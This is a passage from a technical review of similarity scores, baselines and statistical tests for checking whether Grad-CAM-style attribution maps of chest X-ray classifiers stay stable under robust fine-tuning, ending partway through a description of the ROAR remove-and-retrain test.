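In the example, both means are 0.45, the numerator is 0.43 and the denominator is 0.59, so $r$ is 0.73. Multiplying a map by a positive number or adding a constant leaves $r$ unchanged, so it depends less on rescaling than IoU does. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (2016), a comparison of scores for predicting where people look, points out that $r$ treats missing heat and surplus heat alike. A low value therefore doesn't show whether the fine-tuned model stopped using a region or started using a new one. $r$ also doesn't account for how far apart the hot regions in the two maps are.

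Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. The cells of $M_0$ have ranks 4, 3, 2 and 1, and those of $M_1$ have ranks 3, 4, 2 and 1, so their Spearman correlation is 0.8. Transformations that preserve the order of the values, such as squaring a map with no negative values, don't change the correlation. *Reasoning Stabilization Point* (2026) uses it for this reason to track how attributions in text models shift from one training epoch to the next. Its drawback is that every rank counts equally. In a map with a small hot region and thousands of nearly cold pixels, the score depends largely on the order of the cold pixels, which nobody would notice in the heatmap.

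For maps with negative values, one also has to decide whether to drop the signs. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), a well-known test of attribution methods, computes Spearman correlation both ways. Without signs, a pixel that changed from strong evidence for the class to equally strong evidence against it counts as unchanged. The choice affects input gradients and signed Grad-CAM maps, but not ordinary Grad-CAM maps, which have no negative values.

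The structural similarity index (SSIM) comes from research on image quality. It slides a small window over both maps and averages the following quantity over all positions:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}=\frac{2\mu_0\mu_1+C_1}{\mu_0^2+\mu_1^2+C_1}\cdot\frac{2\sigma_{01}+C_2}{\sigma_0^2+\sigma_1^2+C_2}$$

Within the window, $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ are the means of the two maps, $\sigma_0^2$ and $\sigma_1^2$ are their variances, and $\sigma_{01}$ is their covariance. The small constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ prevent division by zero. If the window covers the whole 2 by 2 map, SSIM is 0.73. This is almost exactly the Pearson correlation because the two maps have equal means and variances.

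Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) prove in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that, for fixed means and non-negative covariance, the expected size of SSIM is smallest when the two maps are uncorrelated. With the variances of the example, that minimum is about 0.003. An attribution method that produces mostly noise therefore gets a low SSIM however little the model has changed. Input gradients are noisy, so a low SSIM between two input-gradient maps is weak evidence that fine-tuning changed anything. SSIM can also be misleadingly high. Where both maps are blank, the formula reduces to $C_1/C_1$ times $C_2/C_2$, which is 1, so two maps with large blank backgrounds can score high even if their hot spots don't match.

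*Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM because of this criticism. It compares maps from a trained network with maps from the same network with random weights, using the Spearman correlation and a correlation of local edge directions (HOG). The edge correlation can be misleading for methods that attribute the output to whole patches of the image, because the patch outlines come from the image and are the same in both maps. For two such methods, LIME and KernelSHAP, the edge correlation was still about 0.86 in two networks with random weights, even though the Spearman correlation was low.

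Displacement measures how far the centre of mass of the heat has moved. For a map with $h$ rows and $w$ columns:

$$D=\frac{\lVert c(M_0)-c(M_1)\rVert}{\sqrt{h^2+w^2}},\qquad c(M)=\frac{\sum_i M(i)\,x_i}{\sum_i M(i)}$$

Here $x_i$ is the position of cell $i$, and the denominator of $D$ is the length of the image's diagonal. In the example, the centre moves 0.22 of a cell to the right and the diagonal is 2.83 cells long, so the displacement is 0.08. Unlike the other scores so far, this one distinguishes a near shift from a far one, but it reduces each map to a single point. If the reference model's heat lay equally on both lungs and the fine-tuned model's lay entirely on the spine between them, the displacement could be zero.

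The earth mover's distance is the least total work needed to turn one map into the other, where work is the amount of heat moved times the distance, after both maps have been scaled to the same total. It is never smaller than the distance between the maps' centres of mass, so it registers any shift between them. It is less sensitive to gaps, because nearby heat can fill them with little work. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* reports that deleting a random half of the above-average pixels from maps of human gaze moved the earth mover's distance only 3% of the way to chance level, compared with 30% for the Pearson correlation.

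The last of the six scores is the change in entropy, which describes how spread out a map is:

$$\Delta H=H(M_0)-H(M_1),\qquad H(M)=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i,\qquad p_i=\frac{M(i)}{\sum_j M(j)}$$

A positive value means that the fine-tuned model's map is more concentrated. In the example $\Delta H$ is 0, because both maps contain the same four numbers. Entropy doesn't depend on location, so heat could move from one lung to the other without changing it. Entropy is useful alongside another score, since it can show that IoU is low because the map grew or shrank.

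Some researchers average several scores into one index. Bahumanya and colleagues rescale six scores to run from 0 to 1, where 1 means no change, and take their mean. The six are SSIM, Spearman correlation, the IoU of the hottest 20%, cosine similarity, the earth mover's distance and a second measure of the distance between two distributions. Giving some scores more weight did not change the ranking of their adaptation methods. An index of 0.9 can mean a slight change in every score or a large change in one, so the separate scores are worth reporting too.

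### When the scores rank the networks differently

Elangovan and Ting report four of these scores for the same pairs of maps, which shows how much the choice of score matters. They trained three ImageNet-pretrained networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes. They trained for ten epochs (passes through the training data) with the body frozen, then for ten more with layers unfrozen, keeping the normalisation layers frozen and using a tenth of the learning rate. They compared the maps from epochs 8 and 19 at a late convolutional layer, with an IoU threshold of 0.2. All three networks ended with an AUC of at least 0.995.

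| Method | Network | IoU | Pearson | Displacement | Entropy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LayerCAM | InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.220 | 0.090 | −0.024 |
| LayerCAM | DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.368 | 0.096 | −0.050 |
| LayerCAM | ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.403 | 0.101 | −0.136 |
| Grad-CAM++ | DenseNet201 | 0.690 | 0.345 | 0.100 | −0.049 |
| Grad-CAM++ | InceptionV3 | 0.643 | 0.386 | 0.136 | +0.275 |
| Grad-CAM++ | ResNet50V2 | 0.383 | 0.506 | 0.138 | −0.516 |

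Their main result is that the top two networks by IoU switch places. They conclude that a network's maps can be called stable only with respect to a particular attribution method.

The same table also supports the conclusion that the claim has to specify which similarity score was used, though Elangovan and Ting don't draw it. With both attribution methods, Pearson correlation ranks the three networks in exactly the opposite order to IoU. ResNet50V2, for example, has the lowest IoU and the highest correlation. Someone who had chosen correlation as the main score would have recommended the network that Elangovan and Ting advise against.

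IoU and correlation can give very different scores for the same pair of maps, as two small examples with an IoU threshold of 0.2 show. If the cells (1.0, 0.3; 0.3, 0.0) become (0.3, 0.3; 1.0, 0.0), the IoU is 1 because the same three cells stay above the threshold, but the correlation is only 0.09. If (1.0, 0.15; 0.15, 0.0) becomes (1.0, 0.3; 0.3, 0.0), the heat stays in place and spreads a little. The correlation is 0.98, but the IoU is 0.33 because the mask grows from one cell to three.

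ResNet50V2 with Grad-CAM++ looks like the second case. Its entropy change of −0.516 bits corresponds to heat spread evenly over about 43% more area. By Elangovan and Ting's formula, the minus sign means that the maps became more diffuse, although they describe the value as extreme concentration. InceptionV3 with LayerCAM looks more like the first case, since its masks overlap well but its peaks don't match. The threshold of 0.2 is low, so the masks may overlap well only because they are large. The published tables don't give their sizes.

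The displacements are between 0.09 and 0.14 of the diagonal, or roughly 29 to 44 pixels in a 224 by 224 image. Elangovan and Ting take the lower values as a sign that the models kept using the same anatomy and reorganised the evidence within it. Displacement alone can't establish this, because the centre of mass can stay in place while heat moves away from it on both sides.

The averages also depend on the classes. To prevent common classes from dominating, Elangovan and Ting weight each class by the inverse of its frequency. Tuberculosis, with 141 test images before filtering, accounts for 53% of every figure in the table above. These are the IoUs for the two leading networks, class by class:

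| Class | Weight | LayerCAM, DenseNet201 | LayerCAM, InceptionV3 | Grad-CAM++, DenseNet201 | Grad-CAM++, InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.235 | 0.833 | 0.806 | 0.816 | 0.622 |
| Pneumonia | 0.087 | 0.711 | 0.774 | 0.677 | 0.606 |
| Tuberculosis | 0.528 | 0.617 | 0.775 | 0.615 | 0.688 |
| COVID-19 | 0.089 | 0.825 | 0.720 | 0.818 | 0.404 |
| Lung opacity | 0.062 | 0.695 | 0.767 | 0.691 | 0.725 |

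Which network scores better depends on the attribution method only for pneumonia. With both methods, DenseNet201 is ahead on normal and COVID-19 images, and InceptionV3 is ahead on tuberculosis and lung opacity. If tuberculosis were excluded and the other classes kept their relative weights, LayerCAM would give 0.79 for DenseNet201 and 0.78 for InceptionV3, so the overall ranking would not reverse between methods. In Elangovan and Ting's significance tests, which run over individual images, InceptionV3 leads by only 0.019 with LayerCAM, and they class an effect of that size as negligible.

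The evidence that the attribution method affects InceptionV3's results is much stronger than the evidence for the reversal. InceptionV3's IoU is lower with Grad-CAM++ in every class, and for COVID-19 it falls from 0.720 to 0.404. DenseNet201's IoU hardly differs between the methods.

Elangovan and Ting also propose a single score for choosing a network, the mean IoU across attribution methods minus the variance. They report 0.736 for DenseNet201 and 0.675 for InceptionV3. Computing the score from the weighted IoUs in their main table gives 0.69 and 0.71 instead, which puts InceptionV3 first. The published values seem to come from averages that weight each image equally.

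### Does one attribution method suffice?

Elangovan and Ting argue that choosing a single attribution method to suit the network and the task isn't enough, because there are no agreed criteria for matching methods to networks, and Grad-CAM dominates medical imaging out of convention. They also argue that changes in the maps matter even when accuracy holds, because clinicians and regulators expect explanations they can trust, and the maps changed even where the predictions stayed correct. This is a good reason to measure the change, but it doesn't show that the change was harmful, since a model may have started using better evidence. They acknowledge that their scores measure consistency and not clinical correctness, which has to be judged against an outside standard.

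The third view they discuss is that attribution methods measure different things, so disagreement between them is normal and even informative. They partly agree, and argue that this is why one method can't support a general claim. That seems right for claims about what a model relies on, but the radiologist's question is narrower. If the hospital shows its staff Grad-CAM maps and wants to know whether those maps stay the same, it needs to test Grad-CAM, and it needs a second method only if it wants to draw conclusions about the model itself.

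Bahumanya and colleagues offer some evidence on how much the results depend on the attribution method. They ranked 17 conditions, including one without adaptation, by how much the maps changed. Their main method was Integrated Gradients, which adds up input gradients along a path from a blank image to the actual one. The resulting ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.56 with the Grad-CAM ranking and 0.59 with the Grad-CAM++ ranking. They conclude that the ranking isn't an artefact of one method, but these correlations are moderate. Four of the 17 conditions left the maps unchanged, presumably with every method, which would by itself raise the correlations.

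The chest X-ray results are indirect evidence about robust fine-tuning. Elangovan and Ting used neither attacks nor noise, and they compared an early stage of training with a later one, so InceptionV3 in particular was still learning the task. They recommend using at least two attribution methods with different mathematical foundations, but LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ both weight the same layer's feature maps by gradients. Large differences between such similar methods make their warning more plausible.

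The comparison is also limited by the number of training runs. The appendix describes one training schedule per network and mentions no repeats or random seeds. The significance tests treat the 2,430 images as the sample, so a p-value below 0.001 means that a difference is unlikely to be due to the selection of images. The tests don't measure how much IoU would vary if the same network were trained again. Maps can differ from seed to seed, and one run per network can't separate that variation from a difference between DenseNet201 and InceptionV3.

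## Which baselines turn a similarity score into a test

DenseNet201's IoU of 0.69 in Elangovan and Ting's chest X-ray comparison is hard to interpret without baselines. If retraining the same network with a new random seed also gave about 0.69, fine-tuning changed the maps no more than a new seed does. If retraining gave 0.95, fine-tuning changed them much more. And if the maps of two unrelated X-rays already had an IoU of 0.6, then 0.69 would be only slightly higher than the score for unrelated images.

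A similarity score can be compared with four baselines: agreement between training runs, agreement between maps of unrelated images, agreement with a random network, and agreement after ordinary fine-tuning on clean images. Each baseline must use the same layer, attribution method and similarity measure as the comparison it calibrates.

### Agreement between training runs

The retraining baseline is the agreement between the maps of models trained alike except for the random seed, a number that determines the chance events in training, such as the starting values of new layers and the order of the images. This agreement is the upper reference point. If the hospital would have deployed either of two such models, it has already accepted that much difference between their maps.

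The agreement between two separately trained models isn't a strict maximum. Fine-tuning starts from the reference model's weights, so after a few tiny steps the new maps are still almost identical to the old ones, and their agreement can exceed this baseline. Two networks trained from scratch will usually agree less than two trained from the same pretrained weights, so researchers need to say which they used.

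Some attribution methods also vary between runs on an unchanged model. *Deep neural network or dermatologist?* (2019), a study of skin images, ran two methods twice on the same network and image. Grad-CAM gave an SSIM of exactly 1. Kernel SHAP, which estimates contributions by hiding random subsets of the image, averaged 0.92, so a score of 0.92 with that method can occur even if the model hasn't changed.

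*Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* gives detailed figures for Grad-CAM. The researchers froze the bodies of six pretrained networks and trained a new head on each, with ten seeds, to predict people's ratings of how authentic AI-generated images look. They used 1,367 images rated by 25 people. For each test image, they compared all 45 pairs of maps from the ten versions of a network.

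| Network | Correlation of maps | IoU, hottest 5% | IoU, hottest 25% | Correlation of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| VGG19 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| ResNet152 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Barlow Twins | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| EfficientNetB3 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| DenseNet161 | 0.78 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.90 |

So a correlation of 0.85 would be normal variation for EfficientNetB3 but a marked change for ResNet152. The abstract singles out EfficientNetB3 as especially stable, which doesn't fit these figures. DenseNet161's predictions were about as consistent as ResNet152's, but its maps were much less consistent. DenseNet161's map correlation also varied widely across images around its average, with a standard deviation of 0.20.

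These values are probably too high to serve as a baseline for full fine-tuning. Because the bodies were frozen, all ten versions of a network had the same feature maps, and only the readout could differ. But two other steps added variation that a change of seed alone wouldn't produce. Each seed came with its own split of the images into training and test sets, and the researchers deleted channels from the last convolutional layer of each version for as long as this reduced its error on the test images.

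To compare different architectures, the researchers averaged each network's ten maps of an image and correlated the averages. The correlations were low to moderate, well below those within architectures, and the two VGG networks' maps were unlike those of the other four. Averaging removes most of the seed variation, so seeds can't explain the disagreement. With a method that masks patches of pixels and records the change in the prediction, the correlations between architectures were near zero, except for 0.35 between the two VGG networks. Correlations between architectures are a useful additional baseline. If a fine-tuned model's maps agree with its reference model's no better than a different architecture's do, little of the original map is left.

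The retraining baseline also depends on which similarity score is used. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024) compares two ResNet-50 networks trained on separate sets of 500,000 ImageNet images. Their Grad-CAM maps had a high SSIM, which the paper attributes to the maps' concentrated, block-like patterns, but the highest-attribution pixels overlapped only modestly. A high SSIM after fine-tuning may therefore be no higher than the SSIM between two networks that share no training images.

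The baseline also changes with the task, as Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) found in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*. They trained InceptionV3 twice on each of two sets of chest X-rays and compared the maps from eight attribution methods. For pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung), the SSIM between the two runs' maps ranged from 0.18 to 0.64, depending on the method. For pneumonia, it ranged from 0.27 to 0.84.

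They counted a method as repeatable if its SSIM exceeded 0.5, the midpoint between no similarity and identity. By this rule, Grad-CAM failed on pneumothorax and passed on pneumonia. But 0.5 is arbitrary, since unrelated maps may score 0.1 with one method and 0.4 with another. Their high baseline is also questionable. It was the agreement between two networks trained separately to mark the diseased area directly, which reached 0.976 for pneumothorax. Because these networks learn from experts' masks, their agreement shows how consistently a network can locate the disease, not how similar two attribution maps can be.

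### Agreement between unrelated images

Photographers tend to put objects in the centre, and on chest X-rays the lungs are always in roughly the same place. Two models' maps can therefore be similar even when the models respond to different evidence. To measure this baseline similarity, one compares the reference model's map of one scan with the fine-tuned model's map of a different scan, and averages the score over many random pairs. This takes little extra computation because the maps already exist, and 500 scans give 249,500 such pairs. Pairing only scans with the same diagnosis gives a stricter baseline, since it also accounts for where a disease usually appears.

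Arun and colleagues show how strong the effect of position can be. They averaged the experts' masks from the training and validation sets and used the result as the map for every test image. They then measured how well it picked out the diseased pixels, using the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. On pneumothorax the average mask scored 0.142, and Grad-CAM's score was not significantly different. On pneumonia the mask scored 0.465 and beat seven of the eight attribution methods. The average mask did at least as well as Grad-CAM without using the test scan, so two models' maps may well agree just because both cover the area where disease usually appears.

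### Agreement with a random network

A network with random weights has learned nothing, but its maps still reflect the image and the architecture. Comparing its maps with the reference model's gives a similarity score that shows how much agreement those two factors produce. A preserved map should score higher than both this baseline and the one from unrelated images, so the higher of the two is the floor for the test.

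Head-only fine-tuning leaves the feature maps unchanged, so a fair floor for the similarity score comes from randomising only the head. Randomising the whole network would set the floor too low and make the attribution maps look better preserved than they are.

A random head is an uninformative baseline for signed maps. Its initial weights are usually as likely as the same weights with all signs reversed. Reversing the signs of a linear head reverses the signed map, and so reverses the sign of its correlation with the reference map. The average correlation over many random heads is therefore zero, even if each map closely resembles the reference map or its negative. Ordinary Grad-CAM maps don't have this symmetry, because Grad-CAM drops negative values, but some of them are blank. Correlation with a blank map is undefined, so the researcher has to decide beforehand how to count those cases.

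### Weight randomisation as a check on the method

Random weights first became popular as a test of attribution methods rather than models. Adebayo and colleagues proposed this test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They reset a trained network's weights to random values block by block, from the output layer down, and compared the map at each stage with the original. They also reset single layers, and they trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised over 95% of the training set. If a method's maps hardly change in these tests, they can't explain what the network learned.

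Input gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backpropagation by Grad-CAM. A method that fails is useless for comparing models before and after fine-tuning, because its maps would look very well preserved whatever had happened to the weights.

Later researchers questioned how much the check proves. Whether a method passes depends on the similarity score and the threshold. In Adebayo and colleagues' SSIM results, Grad-CAM was among the least changed methods, along with the two that failed. Arun and colleagues set each method's threshold at the average SSIM between its maps for 50 random pairs of X-rays. With these thresholds, Guided Backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM passed on both datasets, while input gradients failed on the pneumothorax dataset.

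The result of comparing maps with those of a random network also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these tasks, plain and guided backpropagation both gave maps that differed visibly from a random network's, so the check gave no reason to prefer either method.

Binder and colleagues object that SSIM favours noisy maps, which follows from their proof about uncorrelated maps. They also object that randomising the upper layers changes less than it seems to. A region that the lower layers don't respond to stays irrelevant whatever the weights above them. When they randomised everything above layer 12 of a VGG-16, a lake and a patch of grass remained unimportant, while the outline of a fish remained visible. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. If one group of activations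 is at least ten times as strong as another group of the same size, their theorem implies that the chance of random weights making the weaker group contribute more to a neuron is at most about 3%. In networks with skip connections, which carry a signal past a layer unchanged, randomising that layer may barely affect the output. In a ResNet-34, the logits before and after this change were still clearly correlated.

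A faithful map should keep some similarity to the original after the model's weights are randomised. Binder and colleagues found that Guided Backpropagation did badly on this randomisation check but clearly beat input gradients in a test that replaces highlighted regions with blurred patches. They concluded that the check can show whether a method reacts to the weights, but can't rank the methods that do.

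*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes two replacements for the 2018 procedure. One averages over noisy samples to reduce the effect of noise. The other avoids similarity scores and measures how much more complex the map becomes when all weights are random. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) still uses the 2018 procedure, with rank and Pearson correlations. A yes-or-no answer is enough for a comparison before and after fine-tuning, and Binder and colleagues accept that use of the 2018 procedure.

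### The clean fine-tuning control

Any fine-tuning changes the weights, so a drop in map agreement after robust fine-tuning doesn't show that the robustness objective caused the drop. The control is a copy of the reference model fine-tuned on clean images. Everything else has to match the robust run: the starting weights, underlying images, number of steps, learning rate, optimiser and choice of trainable layers. For adversarial fine-tuning, the two runs should have the same number of steps rather than the same computing time, because the attack makes each step take much more computation.

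The control's agreement with the reference model shows how much fine-tuning alone changes the maps, and the gap between the control's score and the robust model's shows how much the robustness objective adds. Some of that gap may come from the size of the weight change rather than its direction. The control trains on clean images, where the reference model's loss is already low, so its gradients may be small and its weights may hardly change, while damaged images produce large gradients. A second control, with a learning rate high enough to move its weights as far as the robust model's, can separate these explanations.

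*Matched-Learning-Rate Analysis of Attention Drift and Transfer Retention in Fine-Tuned CLIP* (Xia, 2026) gives good evidence for matching the learning rate. Xia compared LoRA, which leaves most pretrained weights in place and trains small corrections to them, with full fine-tuning of CLIP's image encoder. Xia ran both methods on two datasets (satellite images and photographs of pets), at four learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.00005 and with five seeds, for a total of 80 runs. For each run, Xia measured how much the spread of the model's attention over an image's 49 patches had changed from the pretrained model, as a percentage change in entropy.

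On the satellite images, full fine-tuning raised the entropy by 1.83% at the lowest learning rate and lowered it by 3.99% at the highest. LoRA raised it by 0.68% to 1.50% at every rate. A comparison at the lowest rate alone would therefore suggest that full fine-tuning broadens attention more than LoRA does, even though it narrows attention at the highest rate. In a related sweep of full fine-tuning on the same images, accuracy barely changed between the lowest rate (98.85%) and 0.00005 (98.89%), although the entropy change went from +1.45% to −4.19%.

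Equal learning rates don't guarantee a fair comparison, however. On the pet photographs, LoRA at the lowest rate left the entropy almost unchanged (+0.01%), but the model classified only 19% of the validation images correctly. It preserved the attention because it had barely learned the task. At the highest rate, LoRA reached 92% accuracy and lowered the entropy by 0.75%. Similarly, a model fine-tuned for robustness may keep its maps because it hasn't become more robust. The hospital should check that accuracy on grainy scans rose before it concludes that the fine-tuning preserves the maps.

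Xia also tested the models on CIFAR-100, a dataset they were not fine-tuned on. The pretrained model classified 60% of the images correctly. Accuracy averaged 11% after full fine-tuning on satellite images and 9% after full fine-tuning on pets, compared with 45% and 58% for LoRA. Runs that kept broader attention tended to keep more of this accuracy, with correlations of 0.61 and 0.90. Xia treats attention as a descriptive measure and not as the cause, which seems right, since larger weight changes could reduce both attention breadth and accuracy.

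The study supports the design of the control, but it isn't evidence that Grad-CAM maps survive robust fine-tuning, because it uses no robustness objective and doesn't compare maps.

### A procedure, with invented numbers

The baselines fit together in a procedure that the hospital could follow:

1. Choose the layer, the attribution method and one main similarity score, and use weight randomisation to confirm that the method reacts to the weights.
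2. Train the reference model with several seeds. Compute the retraining baseline from all pairs of these models, and the floor from unrelated scans and random networks.
3. Fix a margin, which is the largest loss of agreement the hospital would accept.
4. Fine-tune two copies of each reference model, one on clean scans and one for robustness, with the same settings.
5. Compare each copy with its own reference model on the same test scans, for the correct class. Do this separately for clean and grainy scans.
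6. Subtract the robust model's agreement from the control's, compute an interval for the difference, and compare that interval with the margin.

The hospital chooses the margin before the robust fine-tuning because a generous margin is easy to justify once the result is known. It can use the baselines to make this choice because they don't involve the robust models.

Suppose the hospital trains five reference models and obtains the following correlations. All the numbers in this example are invented.

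| Comparison | Mean correlation | Share of attainable agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated scans (floor) | 0.35 | 0% |
| Robust model with its reference model | 0.71 | 77% |
| Clean control with its reference model | 0.79 | 94% |
| Reference models with different seeds | 0.82 | 100% |

With $a$ for the agreement in question, $f$ for the floor and $s$ for the agreement between seeds, the last column is:

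$$R=\frac{a-f}{s-f}$$

For the robust model this is $(0.71-0.35)/(0.82-0.35)=0.36/0.47$, or 77%. For the control it is $0.44/0.47$, or 94%. Ordinary fine-tuning thus lowers the score by 6 percentage points, and the robustness objective lowers it by another 17. The 77% is a position on the scale from 0.35 to 0.82, not the share of scans that kept their map. A value above 100% is possible because the agreement between seeds isn't a strict maximum.

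The share becomes unreliable when $s$ is close to $f$. SmoothGrad averages input gradients over noisy copies of an image, and its maps had an SSIM of only 0.176 between Arun and colleagues' two pneumothorax networks. If unrelated images gave 0.15, the whole scale would be 0.026 wide, and a trivial change in agreement would change the share greatly. It is then better to say that this method and score can't answer the question.

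The test uses the raw difference, 0.79 − 0.71 = 0.08. Suppose the hospital had set a margin of 0.05, roughly a tenth of the distance from the floor to the agreement between seeds. It now needs to know how precisely it has measured the 0.08.

The bootstrap estimates the part of the uncertainty that comes from the selection of scans. A program draws scans at random from the test set, with replacement, until it has a set of the original size, and then recomputes the difference. It repeats this a few thousand times. For each scan drawn, it uses the maps from all the models, so the comparison stays paired and scans that are difficult for every model add less noise. If some patients have several scans, the program should draw patients instead. Suppose the standard deviation of the recomputed differences is 0.004.

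The rest of the uncertainty comes from the training runs, and it can easily be larger. Xia's comparison of three seeds per method on the satellite images implies a standard deviation between seeds of about 0.19% of the pretrained model's entropy, while entropy varied by only about 0.06% between subsets of the images. Suppose the differences for the hospital's five seeds are 0.05, 0.07, 0.08, 0.09 and 0.11. Their mean is 0.08, with a standard error of 0.010. Combining the uncertainty from the seeds and the scans gives a standard error of $\sqrt{0.010^2+0.004^2}\approx0.011$. Resampling only five seeds, as was done with the scans, would make the interval too narrow. The t-distribution is safer because it allows for small samples, and it gives a 90% interval from about 0.057 to 0.103.

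An equivalence test at the 5% level concludes that two quantities are practically the same only if this 90% interval lies entirely within the margin, here −0.05 to 0.05. The hospital's interval lies entirely above 0.05, so the robustness objective reduced agreement by more than the hospital was willing to accept. With a mean difference of 0.025 and the same precision, the interval would run from 0.002 to 0.048, and the objective's effect on the maps would be detectable but small enough to accept. If the interval crossed 0.05, the test would be inconclusive. Since only a loss of agreement matters to the hospital, it could also test the upper limit alone.

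The usual significance test is for whether the difference is zero, and researchers often treat a non-significant result as evidence that nothing changed. If the hospital had trained only the first and last of its five seeds, the differences would be 0.05 and 0.11. The mean would still be 0.08, but the 90% interval from the seeds alone would run from −0.11 to 0.27. That difference is not significant, so by this reasoning the maps would count as preserved. Training fewer models would make it easier to reach that conclusion. The equivalence test is inconclusive in this case, and the hospital would have to train more models to get a conclusive result.

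## Whether a similar or a changed map still explains the model

Suppose the hospital trains the extra models, and the equivalence test finds that the robustness objective hardly changed its Grad-CAM maps. This doesn't show that either model uses the regions its maps highlight, because similar maps can both be wrong. A large change would be just as hard to interpret. Fine-tuning can change maps while accuracy stays the same, as Park, Yang and colleagues (2020) observed with compressed networks in *Attribution Preservation in Network Compression for Reliable Network Interpretation*. The new map may be wrong, or it may correctly show that the model now uses different evidence.

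### How Grad-CAM loses position

Grad-CAM averages gradients across positions, which causes problems in networks that end in a linear layer with a separate weight for each position. In such a network, the same pattern can raise the class score in one place and lower it in another, and averaging removes this difference.

An example network has one feature map on a 2 by 2 grid. The activation is 4 in both upper cells and 0 in the lower cells. The logit is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its cell's weight. The lower cells have weight 0, and fine-tuning swaps the weights of the two upper cells.

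| Top left, top right | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 3, −1 | −1, 3 |
| Signed Grad-CAM map | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| HiResCAM map | 12, −4 | −4, 12 |
| Logit | 8 | 8 |

The average of the four weights is 0.5, so Grad-CAM highlights both upper cells equally. Before fine-tuning, the top right cell lowers the logit, and setting its activation to zero would raise the logit from 8 to 12. After fine-tuning, the model relies on the top right cell instead of the top left one. The Grad-CAM map stays the same, so every measure of map agreement would give a perfect score.

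HiResCAM, from Draelos and Carin, avoids this because it doesn't average the gradients:

$$H^c=\sum_k\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k}\odot A^k$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication cell by cell. If a single linear layer follows the last convolutional layer, the gradients are that layer's weights, so the values of $H^c$ sum to the logit minus the bias. Draelos and Carin use this to prove that, in such networks, HiResCAM highlights exactly the locations that raise the class score.

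Neither method has this guarantee in networks that end in several fully connected layers, such as VGG. In ResNets and DenseNets, the two methods give the same map at the last convolutional layer, so both have the guarantee. It applies to cells of the feature map rather than pixels, and in a deep network one cell of the last layer can depend on most of the image. It also covers a single logit rather than the differences between logits, which is why Piland and colleagues criticise the whole family of methods.

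Draelos and Carin tested how much the averaging matters in practice on PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of photographs of 20 kinds of objects, using versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without average pooling. In the ResNet version, the mean distance between the Grad-CAM map and the cells' actual contributions ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes. HiResCAM's distance was zero by construction. Crowd workers who compared the two maps for 250 image–class pairs mostly judged Grad-CAM's highlights to be bigger, smoother and more focused on the object. In two chest CT examples, Grad-CAM made it seem that a network had based lung findings on the heart and the body wall, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs for the same network and scan.

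### Scoring maps against object masks

The pointing game comes from *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016), which used it to compare how well attribution methods find an object in a crowded scene. The score is the share of maps whose highest point falls inside the object's mask or bounding box. *Score-CAM* (2019) extended the game to the whole map. Its energy-based version divides the heat inside the box $B$ by all the heat in the map:

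$$E=\frac{\sum_{i\in B}M(i)}{\sum_i M(i)}$$

The two versions can score the same maps very differently. *G-CAME* (2023), which deals with object detectors, reports that maps from the D-RISE method had their highest point inside the correct box in 86% of cases, but that only 18.4% of their heat fell inside it. The energy score also depends on the size of the object, since a uniform map scores whatever share of the image the box covers. The lungs fill much of a chest X-ray, so even a useless map could score well against a mask of both lungs.

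*Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021) measured the energy score on 1,000 ImageNet images and found 47.8% for Grad-CAM and 52.4% for the best of six related methods. It treats the score as a sign of reliability because a dependable map can be expected to overlap with the object. But if a classifier recognises trains by the tracks, a faithful map has to highlight the tracks. Draelos and Carin therefore argue that overlap with object masks should never be used to judge whether an explanation is correct. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) credits Jacovi and Goldberg with the distinction between faithfulness and plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation looks to people.

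Draelos and Carin's own results show that a less faithful method can score higher against object masks. With the best threshold for each method and class, Grad-CAM's maps had an average IoU with the masks of 31.8% in the ResNet version, while those of HiResCAM, which is exact for that network, had 29.1%. Grad-CAM probably scored higher because its maps spread beyond the locations the network used and so covered more of the object.

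Masks are more useful for judging models. If a method is known to be faithful for both models, a higher mask score after fine-tuning means the new model relies more on the object. Otherwise, a higher score, such as the one on CLIP, could come from a change in the model or in how well the map describes it. Suppose the hospital's model relied on the text label in the corner both before and after fine-tuning, but its heatmap moved from the label to the lungs. The mask score would rise even though the map had become wrong.

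### Removing pixels and retraining

Removal tests don't require anyone to decide where the evidence should be. The basic version, the deletion test, removes the highlighted pixels without changing the model. But images with missing pixels look unlike anything in the training data, which can itself cause errors. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) removed 90% of the pixels of ImageNet pictures at random, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. When they trained new networks on pictures damaged in this way, accuracy was 63.5%, so most of the information was still there but the original network couldn't use it.

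Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), avoids this problem:

1. Compute a map for every training and test image with the trained model.
2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour. Repeat this for several fractions, from 10% to 90%.
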